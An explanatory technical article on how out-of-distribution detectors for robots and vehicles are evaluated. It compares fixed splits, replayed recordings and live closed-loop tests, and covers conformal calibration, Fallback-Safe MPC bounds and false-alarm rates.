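# Offline and Online Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detectors: Why Replaying Recorded Streams Can Overstate Deployed Performance

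## What an out-of-distribution detector does and three ways to test it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether the inputs to a machine-learning model still resemble the data it was trained on. Models tend to do well on inputs like their training examples but can fail without warning on others. The detector, or monitor, therefore runs beside the model and raises an alarm when the inputs differ too much from the training data. In a robot or vehicle, the alarm usually makes the machine brake, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler program.

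Researchers mostly score out-of-distribution detectors on stored data, either separate images or recordings played back in order. A deployed detector, however, has limited time for each input, and its alarms change what the machine does and therefore what the machine's sensors record next. Whether a detector that scores well on stored data also performs well in deployment depends on what it computes and which conditions the test keeps fixed.

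### Inputs unlike the training data

The field has no agreed definition of an OOD input. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the meaning is usually implicit and varies with the application. Two common cases are covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images has to fly at night. In a semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, typically because something new appears. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that meets a fox.

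A learned controller (or policy) is a function from sensor readings to actions. Training shapes that function only where there are examples. Elsewhere, an ordinary controller cannot decline to act, so it still outputs an action, which may be badly wrong. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measured this with learned drivers in a simulator built from real driving logs. Changing only day to night reduced success by about 31% on average, while changing dry weather to rain reduced it by about 7%. Controllers that used features from large pretrained image models were far more robust, and stayed above 85% success with three conditions changed at once.

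Being unlike the training data and causing a failure are separate properties of an input, and how much they overlap depends on the controller. Six robot models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% success when the camera viewpoint moved, but lost little performance when the lighting changed. Controllers can also fail when no single input looks unusual. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), six models that normally completed 92–99% of simulated manipulation tasks completed 17–35% when images from one camera were stale, meaning delayed, frozen or repeated from earlier. A stale image can look ordinary but not match the robot arm's current position, and a detector that scores images one at a time is unlikely to detect that mismatch.

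### From input to alarm

A detector reduces each input, or each moment of a run, to one number, its score. One of the simplest scores is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. Engineers describe each input by a short list of numbers $x$. From the training data they compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score of a new input is

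$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark that injects faults into the runs of a learned controller, includes this detector and adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ when the matrix is hard to invert. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies the same distance to the internal features of a neural network, but measures it to the nearest class mean instead of one overall mean.

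Take a small vehicle with a camera, and describe each frame by its brightness and its contrast. Suppose that over the training drives brightness averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and contrast averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5. If the two vary independently, the score is a sum of two squares:

$$z = \left(\frac{\text{brightness}-50}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{contrast}-20}{5}\right)^2.$$

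A washed-out snowy frame with brightness 70 and contrast 10 is two standard deviations above the training mean in brightness and two below it in contrast, so it scores 4 + 4 = 8. If brighter training frames usually had more contrast too, with a correlation of 0.8, the same frame would score 40, because training frames were rarely both bright and low in contrast. A frame with brightness 70 and contrast 30 would score only 4.4.

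The alarm needs a threshold. Engineers often set it using only normal data, since they cannot know in advance what abnormal conditions the machine will meet. Suppose ten normal frames that were not used to fit the detector score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.3, 3.0, 4.1 and 6.8. A threshold of 5 flags one of the ten. Five snowy frames, collected afterwards as a check, score 3.5, 5.6, 8, 11 and 15, so the same threshold flags four of them.

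| Threshold | Normal frames flagged | Snowy frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the oddest normal frame scores higher than the mildest snowy one.

An alarm alone does not prevent harm. As Sinha and colleagues stress, a robot always has to take some action, so engineers must also supply a fallback, the safer behaviour that the alarm triggers. Braking is enough for a small vehicle on an empty track, but a drone has to land, and landing on a busy road with limited sensing would itself be hazardous.

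### Counting the errors

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of abnormal inputs that it lets through. In the example, a threshold of 5 gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%. Both rates are per frame, but for a machine the rate per run often matters more, and the two can differ greatly. If each normal frame independently had a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, a run of 300 frames would have a 95% chance of at least one needless stop. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true figure is usually lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

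Some robot monitors are therefore designed around runs. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames in a row. The threshold is set so that a small fixed share of successful runs would produce a false alarm.

The most common summary metric is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate for abnormal inputs against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the snowy frame scores higher in 47 of the 50 pairs of one snowy and one normal frame, so the AUROC is 0.94.

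The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it describes deployed detectors poorly because they must run at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested one well-known detector with a single threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. The detector missed 4.3% of the images in one abnormal dataset and 50.9% in another. Benchmarks often choose a separate threshold for each abnormal dataset, which hides this variation.

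The AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of the abnormal condition to the first alarm, and testers must decide what to record if no alarm comes. Mittag and colleagues record the end of the run as the alarm time, and *ReAP* (2026), which studies robot failures, similarly assigns a missed failure the full length of the run. In the simulated lunar lander that Mittag and colleagues used, the detector with the best average AUROC (0.874) was also the slowest. Its first alarm came on average 272 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334, because they had set its threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data. A detector with a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) took 49 steps.

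"False positive" can refer to either of a detector's two errors. Much of the OOD literature treats normal inputs as the "positive" class, so an abnormal input that the detector accepts is a "false positive". Lee and colleagues label the classes this way, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines its error rate accordingly, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Roboticists tend to mean the reverse. When Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) write in *Demo Abstract* that their vehicle can reach the end of the track without a false positive, they mean without a needless stop. A "5% false positive rate" can therefore mean that the detector accepts 5% of abnormal inputs or that it flags 5% of normal ones.

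Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, along with papers that don't specify which one they follow. One survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the rate as the share of abnormal inputs accepted as normal, but in the same sentence connects it with "false alarms", which are the opposite error. From here on, a miss is an abnormal input or run that gets no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a normal one.

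### The whole machine as the thing to measure

Suppose a drone's vision system fails to recognise a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. The two errors count equally on a test set, but in flight missing the bird will probably do no harm, while missing the tree may bring the drone down. This difference is central to what Sinha and colleagues call the system-level view, which focuses on how reliably the whole robot behaves under unfamiliar conditions. The accuracy of one component on independent samples is only part of what determines that reliability.

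They give two further reasons. First, a robot's inputs arrive in a stream and are correlated over time. A perception model may have trained on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a car will probably meet only one kind on a given trip, so an error caused by the weather can persist for the whole drive. Second, the robot's actions influence its later inputs. If engineers collect data while a drone flies slowly and cautiously, then let it fly aggressively, it gets into situations the data didn't cover.

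*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal OOD score as the probability density of the input under abnormal conditions divided by its density under normal ones. No other score gives fewer misses at the same false-alarm rate. But the ratio doesn't include the consequences of errors in the task, so even an ideal detector only ranks inputs by how strongly they indicate abnormal conditions. Whether an abnormal input matters depends on the controller, the fallback and the situation.

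Component scores are still useful. They are easy to compute, and they measure the detector alone, whereas a crash may be caused by the brakes. But because they cover only part of the system, *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates the monitor and the intervention together.

### Three tests of one small vehicle

Yuhas and Easwaran use a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that drives through a miniature town where rubber ducks represent pedestrians. Confetti dropped in front of the camera represents snow. The detector looks for patterns of image motion that were absent from the training drives, and an alarm triggers an emergency stop. A tester could examine such a vehicle in three ways.

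The simplest test uses a fixed split. The tester collects frames with and without snow, labels them and scores each one with the detector, in any order. The detector's output doesn't affect the images or labels. The results are an AUROC and the per-frame rates of misses and false alarms. The test can't measure detection delay because it ignores the order of the frames.

In a replay, the tester feeds a recorded drive to the detector in its original order. The detector can now use memory, such as waiting for three high scores in a row, and the tester can measure delay from the moment the snow starts. But the detector's output cannot change what happens in the recording. If the alarm comes four seconds into the drive, the next frame still shows the view from a vehicle that kept moving. The corresponding term in driving research is open-loop evaluation, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous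 Driving* (2026) notes that it leaves out accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, and recovery. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop scores, which cover situations the recorded expert got into, from closed-loop scores, which cover those the tested system gets itself into.

In a live test the detector runs with the controller, in simulation or on the real vehicle, and an alarm stops the vehicle. The tester can fix the route, the starting point, the software and when the snow falls, but not the camera frames, because after an alarm the camera shows the view from a stationary vehicle. The tester can still measure delay and false alarms per run, and can now also count collisions, needless stops and completed trips, and measure the distance left to an obstacle. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas,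 Feng and colleagues, 2021) measured this distance in braking runs with a real Duckiebot. Because two detectors no longer receive the same inputs, a fair comparison takes many runs.

Some tests mix these arrangements, so one has to check which parts can respond to which. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car receives simulated images that depend on its own movements, but the surrounding traffic follows recorded paths and would not react if the car braked. Mittag and colleagues apply some of their faults during a simulated flight, so the controller reacts to them as they happen. The detectors score the record only after the flight ends, so their scores cannot affect it. This makes it a replay test for the detectors, although Mittag and colleagues call it "online".

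The word "online" causes a good deal of confusion because it has two meanings. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), online testing means running a network in a closed loop with its surroundings. In machine learning more broadly, an online method takes examples one at a time and updates itself after each. It can do this on a recording, so a detector can be online in this second sense without ever having influenced a machine. Here, "live test" refers to the first meaning, and "adaptive detector" refers to a detector that is online in the second sense because it changes its threshold or scoring during use.

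A replay score can differ from deployed performance for four reasons, all or none of which may apply to a given system. First, the alarm can affect later inputs, though not if the detector only writes it to a log. Second, the vehicle keeps moving while the detector processes an input, and on the Duckiebot of Yuhas and colleagues the detector skipped frames that arrived while it was busy. Third, conditions can drift, so that the inputs, or what counts as normal, no longer match the recording. Fourth, an adaptive detector depends on feedback about its past decisions, which may arrive differently in use than in a recording.

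## When replay gives the right answer, in theory

If a detector can only raise alarms, a recording of the unmonitored machine is a fair test of it up to the first alarm. Until then, the detector changes nothing, so the monitored machine behaves exactly like an unmonitored one. Alarms can affect later inputs, and a recording cannot respond to them. Of the four reasons why replay and deployment can differ, this looks the hardest to get around, but it applies only after the first alarm.

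### Up to the first alarm

Imagine two copies of the same drive. Both vehicles start from the same place, use the same controller and meet the same snow, the same bumps and the same camera noise. Only one of them carries a detector that can make it brake. Write $x_t$ for the camera frame at step $t$, $u_t$ for the action, $\pi$ for the controller and $w_t$ for everything random at that step. Until an alarm comes, both vehicles follow

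$$u_t = \pi(x_0,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F(u_0,\dots,u_t;\; w_0,\dots,w_{t+1}),$$

where $F$ stands for the physics of the vehicle, the road and the camera. The first frames are identical. If the frames match up to step $t$ and there has been no alarm, both vehicles take the same action, so the next frames match too. By induction the two drives agree frame for frame, up to and including the frame that triggers the first alarm. Replaying the unmonitored drive therefore gives the same first-alarm time as the live test, and over many drives it gives the same distribution of first-alarm times.

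The argument assumes that the controller and environment are the same in deployment as in the recording, and that the detector affects neither before it raises an alarm. The detector doesn't have to be accurate or fixed. It may wait for three high scores in a row or adjust its threshold as it runs, as long as everything it uses is in the recording.

Replay also gives the right false-alarm rate per run, because that rate depends only on whether a normal run contains a first alarm. If a detector raises an alarm in 30 of 1,000 recorded normal drives, the estimate for deployment is 3%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. A live test of 1,000 normal drives would have the same sampling error and cost far more. Replay gives the right detection delay only if the tester stops scoring each recording at its first alarm. Suppose the detector raises a needless alarm two seconds into a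 drive and the snow starts at four seconds. A tester who keeps scoring after the first alarm may credit the detector with a prompt alarm at 4.5 seconds, although the live vehicle would already have stopped.

Some robot monitors set their thresholds using whole recorded runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *ReAP* both use conformal prediction, a family of methods that use ranks in past data to give guarantees about the next case. Both compute the average score at each moment from about 30% of the recorded successful runs, and use the other 70% to set how far above that average the threshold lies. Each run in the larger group contributes one number, its greatest rise above the average, scaled by how much scores usually vary at that moment.

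The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs together is equally likely. The new run's number is then equally likely to take any rank. With 99 recorded runs and a threshold at the 95th smallest number, the false-alarm rate per run is at most 5%, meaning that a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at any point.

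Calibrating a threshold on pieces of a recorded stream, rather than on whole streams, can produce more false alarms than intended. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents in predictive maintenance, is designed to flag on average no more than 5% of a clean machine's time windows. In simulated fleets where every machine ran until it failed, a threshold chosen window by window flagged 9.8%. Thresholds chosen over whole machine histories flagged between 2.1% and 3.4% when the calibration and test fleets came from the same source.

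### After the first alarm

If a detector raises alarms at minutes two, three and seven of a ten-minute recording, the live vehicle would brake at minute two and never reach the situation recorded at minute three. The recording doesn't show whether the vehicle would stop safely, how long it would stand still, or whether the detector would raise another alarm when the controller takes over from a standstill. Replay therefore can't measure the number of alarms per hour or the share of time spent in the fallback for a machine that resumes its work.

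Replay can overestimate or underestimate how often a detector would stop the vehicle. One flurry of snow may trigger twenty alarms in replay but only one stop in use. In other cases, the live vehicle may stop where snow fills the view, then resume and stop again every few seconds. Per-frame error rates over a whole recording have the same weakness, since many frames come after the point where the live vehicle would have braked.

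An unmonitored recording shows what happens without an alarm. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines an unsafe situation for its driver-warning system as one that becomes dangerous if nobody corrects it. When a live vehicle brakes in response to an alarm, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have crashed. A recording that continues to a crash or a safe arrival shows whether a warning was warranted, but measuring the benefit of braking requires other experiments.

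### A recording made by another controller

Developers often have many hours of human driving and want to use it to test a detector that will run beside a learned controller. Even if the controller copies the human closely, its driving can end up very different from the human's. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that one mistake can take the controller somewhere the human never went, where it has no examples to copy and makes further mistakes.

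Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A run has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learned controller $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

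$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the intuition. A controller that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and if it never recovers, it is in error for all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. On the expert's recordings, a controller that disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand makes an average of 0.3 mistakes per 300-step run. If it runs live and never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of about 41 steps per run in error. Doubling the run length doubles the figure on recordings to 0.6 but raises the live figure to about 149.

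This is a worst case, which Rajaraman and colleagues state for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. Ross and colleagues show that some problems reach quadratic growth, but that growth is only linear when mistakes are easy to recover from. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. This bound is hard to apply to recordings, because $\varepsilon$ is here the error rate in the situations that the *learned* controller gets into, and measuring that takes live runs.

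Later papers differ on how typical the quadratic case is. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a learner could solve Ross and Bagnell's original example perfectly after a single demonstration, but they also construct harder problems in which no learner can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert while it acts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines the apparent gap between learning from recordings and learning with live access to the expert. The worst case is more severe for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs systems in which the expected error grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it nears a ceiling. At that rate, it doubles about every eleven steps.

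The matching argument from the first-alarm case turns these results about controllers into a limit for detectors. If the expert and the learned controller run under the same disturbances, their inputs stay identical until they first disagree. The chance of any disagreement in a run is at most $T\varepsilon$, so the share of runs with an alarm can differ by at most $T\varepsilon$ between the two controllers. In the example that is 0.3, so a 2% alarm rate on the expert's recordings is compatible with a rate of up to 32% in use. For quantities that add up over a run, such as the number of flagged frames, the limit is $T$ times larger, or $T^2\varepsilon$. Only measurement can show whether real controllers come near these limits, but experiments with steering networks, described later, did find errors accumulating.

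### Detectors that act before they alarm

Some controllers read the detector's score at every step, for example to slow a vehicle in proportion to the score. The detector then influences the drive from the first frame, so the live drive and the replay are no longer identical up to the alarm. Suppose such a vehicle carries Yuhas and Easwaran's detector, which looks for unfamiliar image motion. Snow raises the score and the vehicle slows, which changes the image motion and may lower the score again. The score might never reach the threshold in the live drive, even though it clearly crosses it in replay.

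In *SentryVLA* (2026), a robot uses a score to choose among several candidate actions. The calibration uses recorded data and covers a single sampled candidate. The paper claims no guarantee for the action the robot selects, for a whole run, or for closed-loop use. If, for example, each of ten candidates independently has a 10% chance that its true error exceeds the calibrated bound, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. When the robot picks the candidate with the most favourable score, that score may well be favourable by mistake.

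The same difficulty arises when robots keep a safety margin that depends on past prediction errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the margins changes the control policy, which may change the distribution of the errors used to set them. It therefore compares the scores before and after an update under the same underlying randomness, just as both copies of the drive had the same snow.

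Even if nothing uses its score, a detector can also affect the drive by sharing a computer with the controller. If it delays each steering command by 50 milliseconds, a car at 10 metres per second travels half a metre further before responding. The drive then differs from a recording made without the detector. One remedy is to make the recordings with the detector running and its alarm disconnected, so that they include the same delays. The tester must also give the replayed detector only the frames it would have had time to process.

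### A changed environment

A recording made in summer gives the right first-alarm times for summer. If the vehicle then drives in winter, the matching argument fails because the recording and the drive no longer share the same snow conditions, even though its other steps still hold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* addresses a similar problem, in which a robot attempts tasks that have no recorded runs. It calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and treats exchangeability as only approximate, so its guarantee on the false-alarm rate is approximate too.

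Detectors can change the environment when many machines carry them. A car that brakes when its detector raises an alarm becomes an obstacle for the car behind, and recordings from a fleet without detectors contain no such obstacles. Each car would still match its own unmonitored drive if the other cars behaved as before, but their detectors change how they drive.

### Calibrating at the first fault

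*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives a bound with a separate term for the effect of any mismatch between the recordings and deployment. The setting is a machine that needs a learned vision system to locate itself, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step, it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again.

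Fallback-Safe MPC always prepares two plans that share their first action. One pursues the task. The other, the fallback, uses only measurements that remain reliable when vision fails, and ends in a *recovery set*, a set of states where the machine can stay safe without vision. For the aircraft, that means standing still on the runway. When an alarm comes, the machine follows the fallback plan from the previous step. The safety proof requires only that the alarm come no later than the first *perception fault*, which is a vision error above a chosen tolerance.

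The calibration looks at each recorded run at one moment only:

1. Find the run's stopping time, which is the step of the first perception fault, or the end of the run if there is none.
2. Note the detector's score at that step.
3. Collect the scores from the runs that did have a fault. This is the calibration set $A$, with $|A|$ members.
4. In use, compare each new score with the set $A$ and raise an alarm unless the new score is lower than nearly all of them. How nearly depends on a chosen risk level $\delta$.

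With $|A|=99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest recorded fault score (ignoring ties). If the next fault resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and the detector misses the fault at only five of them. The rule comes from Luo and colleagues, who applied it to separate situations. Scores within a run depend on one another, so a 5% miss rate for separate moments would not by itself apply to a whole run. Taking one moment from each run avoids this problem because the runs are independent.

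The resulting bound is

$$\text{miss rate} \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

A miss here is a run that reaches its first perception fault without an alarm at or before it. (The sentence after the bound in the paper mistakenly presents $\delta + 1/(|A|+1)$ as the probability of a timely warning.) The second term of the bound allows for rounding when the ranks don't divide evenly. The third is the total variation distance between recorded and deployed conditions at the first fault, where "conditions" means the machine's state, its estimate of that state and the detector's score. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The probability that the detector raises no alarm can therefore rise by at most this distance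 between recording and deployment.

| δ | Recorded faults | TV | Bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 999 | 0.10 | 0.151 |

With 99 recorded faults, a modest mismatch of 0.10 raises the bound from 0.06 to 0.16. Ten times as many recordings from the same mismatched source would barely lower the bound.

Sinha and colleagues note that the TV term has no tight bound without further assumptions. A developer can assume a limit on how far deployment departs from the calibration data and widen the calibrated bounds accordingly, an approach that *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes for a related kind of monitor. With the formula above, a developer who wants at most 10% misses, has 99 recorded faults and assumes that TV is at most 0.04 can use $\delta=0.05$.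 The 10% guarantee then depends on TV actually being at most 0.04.

The better option is to make the third term zero. Sinha and colleagues record the calibration runs with Fallback-Safe MPC itself, in the environment where the machine will operate. A supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback exactly at the first fault. Using the same controller matters because preparing a fallback changes the machine's behaviour before any alarm. In one of their simulations, a drone that has to cross a road slows down before reaching it until the drone has found a landing plan on the far side. A recording made with an ordinary controller would not include this slowdown.

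Their corollary states that the recorded and deployed distributions at the first fault are then equal, but it doesn't account for the fact that the deployed distribution covers only runs with no earlier alarm. Early alarms remove runs with high scores, so the remaining runs may have unusually low scores when the fault arrives. The first-alarm argument fixes this by matching each deployed run with the run that the perfect supervisor would have allowed. If the detector misses the fault, the two runs are identical up to that point, so it also raises no alarm at the first fault of the supervised run. The ranking argument limits how often that happens, so the bound holds without the TV term.

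With the repair, the bound covers misses as a share of all runs that would have had a fault if no early alarm had stopped them. Suppose there are 100 such runs, early alarms stop 60 of them, and the detector misses the fault in 5 of the other 40. The bound then applies to a miss rate of 5%, although the detector missed 12.5% of the faults that actually occurred. The 5% is the relevant figure for safety, since the machine had already stopped in the 60 runs with early alarms.

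The guarantee also requires enough recorded faults. To guarantee at most 5% misses, the rule needs more than 19 of them; otherwise it must raise an alarm every time. Luo and colleagues prove that any distribution-free rule based only on the ranking of scores has this kind of limit. With nine recorded faults, no such rule can guarantee at most 5% misses without flagging at least half of the safe cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses all 25 recorded unsafe quadcopter flights for calibration and can enforce a miss rate as low as 1 in 26, or 3.8%. A competing method that could use only ten for calibration could not go below 1 in 11.

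The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 recorded faults and a 5% target, a calibrated detector's true miss rate varies around 5% from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Luo and colleagues accept this kind of guarantee because it needs little data. They find that about 30 unsafe examples suffice in practice, whereas certifying a fixed threshold by standard statistical methods would take about 600 for the same 5% at 95% confidence. They add that misses may cluster, which matters much more to the operator of a large fleet than to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime.

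### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. They trained the vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In twenty demonstration runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway each time.

For the main test, each run started in clear weather. With probability one third, the view began to deteriorate after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise of varying severity. The detector's score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. A perception fault was an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Calibration used 100 runs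 and testing used 900 others. If roughly a third of the 100 had a fault, the threshold was based on about thirty scores.

The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every risk level tested. The false-alarm rate, defined as the share of runs where the fallback was triggered without a perception fault, was close to zero for targets as strict as 5%. With a target of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

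The simulator could continue each stopped run as if there had been no alarm, and over 80% of those runs would have ended in failure. The other stops, just under a fifth, were needless because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without help. The false-alarm rate can still be near zero because a perception fault is only an error in the position estimate, and some such errors do no harm. Whether the false-alarm rate or the rate of needless stops matters more depends on how disruptive a needless stop is, and on a busy taxiway it could be very disruptive.

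The test runs drew their weather from the same distribution as the calibration runs and used the same controller, so the experiment confirms the bound in a setting designed to satisfy its assumptions. It can't show how large the TV term would be at another airport or in weather that wasn't simulated. It also doesn't test what happens if the aircraft starts moving again, because Fallback-Safe MPC does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm. That restriction fits the theory, since a machine that stops permanently has only a first alarm, but most robots and vehicles have to keep operating after one.

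## Studies that score detectors on recorded data

The bounds in the previous section assume that a recording resembles deployment and that the test scores the event that matters. Many published tests on stored data violate one of these assumptions. The choice of event is a problem even in the simplest test, the fixed split.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A fixed split labels each image as normal or abnormal, but a machine's operator mainly wants to know when the model's answer is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much these two targets differ. They took three standard image collections as normal data and paired each with nine abnormal sets. Each abnormal set contained new classes, normal images with altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, or adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed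 to fool a network. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios.

A simulated OOD detector that copied the labels, and so was perfect, still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in half of the scenarios with new classes, because networks also misclassify some ordinary images. It missed more errors in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. In one example, moderate brightening lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

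The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of normal images and, necessarily, every image of a new class. On a split with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or 5.7%. With 10,000 normal images and only 100 new-class images, it misses 600 of 700 errors, or 86%. Abnormal inputs are usually rare in deployment, so a balanced split overstates how well OOD detection protects against errors.

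Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose internal features fall outside boxes drawn around the training data, caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin. It did not stand out when they scored the monitors on OOD labels, so a developer relying on those scores could easily have chosen another monitor.

Later work supports this. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two classifiers on the same images with different methods. One was better at detecting unfamiliar images, while the other was better at ranking its own answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The researchers recommend using two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors. Adding an OOD score helped considerably when the abnormal images were very unlike the training data, but only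 marginally when they were similar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors measure a classifier's uncertainty or the distance between its internal features rather than unfamiliarity. An ordinary but ambiguous image can score high on uncertainty.

A detector's performance also depends on the dataset. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared methods across seventeen image domains and found that the Mahalanobis distance did best on average but failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method with the best worst-case performance failed badly on two other datasets. Labels can also be wrong. One image that a standard benchmark treats as far from ImageNet was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet image.

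Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors directly against the model's errors. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this on recorded drives, with a monitor that reads the internal activations of a lidar object detector. The monitor tries to identify frames in which the object detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead, which happened in 15% of the test frames. It reached an AUROC of 0.686 from single frames and 0.704 from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. At a threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, the four-frame version also flagged 76% of the frames without one. The object detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect.

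### False alarms per hour

A continuous recording lets a tester count false alarms over time. At 10 frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, the operating point in many papers, would flag 1,800 of them. To flag only one normal frame an hour, it would need a rate of 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003%.

Ordinary image test sets are too small to check such a low false-alarm rate. A detector would probably raise no false alarms on 10,000 normal images whether it met the target or had twice the permitted rate. A long recording can provide enough data. If false alarms arise independently, three hours of normal operation without one give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one an hour.

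Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, converted surveillance scores into hourly counts in an audit of four video datasets and four pretrained image networks. For each pairing, Rashidi stored the features of normal frames from one dataset, then scored test frames by their distance from the nearest stored features. The average AUROC was 0.704 when the normal and test frames came from the same dataset and 0.499, or chance, when they came from different ones. The network with the highest same-dataset score dropped the most when tested on a different dataset. Replacing the nearest-neighbour score with a Mahalanobis distance made almost no difference.

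Rashidi then set each threshold to catch 90% of the abnormal frames. Assuming 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the median across all the tests was about 31,931 false alarms an hour. A detector that flagged 90% of frames at random would produce about 32,400. The figure for tests within one dataset was somewhat lower, at 26,406.

These figures are per frame. Rashidi describes the result as roughly nine alarms every second, but an operator would see a long run of flagged frames as one alarm that never clears. The detector was also deliberately simple, and published systems often report an AUROC above 0.85 on their own datasets. The audit is therefore more useful for showing how poorly a detector's model of normality transfers between cameras than for estimating the best rate a tuned system could reach on one camera.

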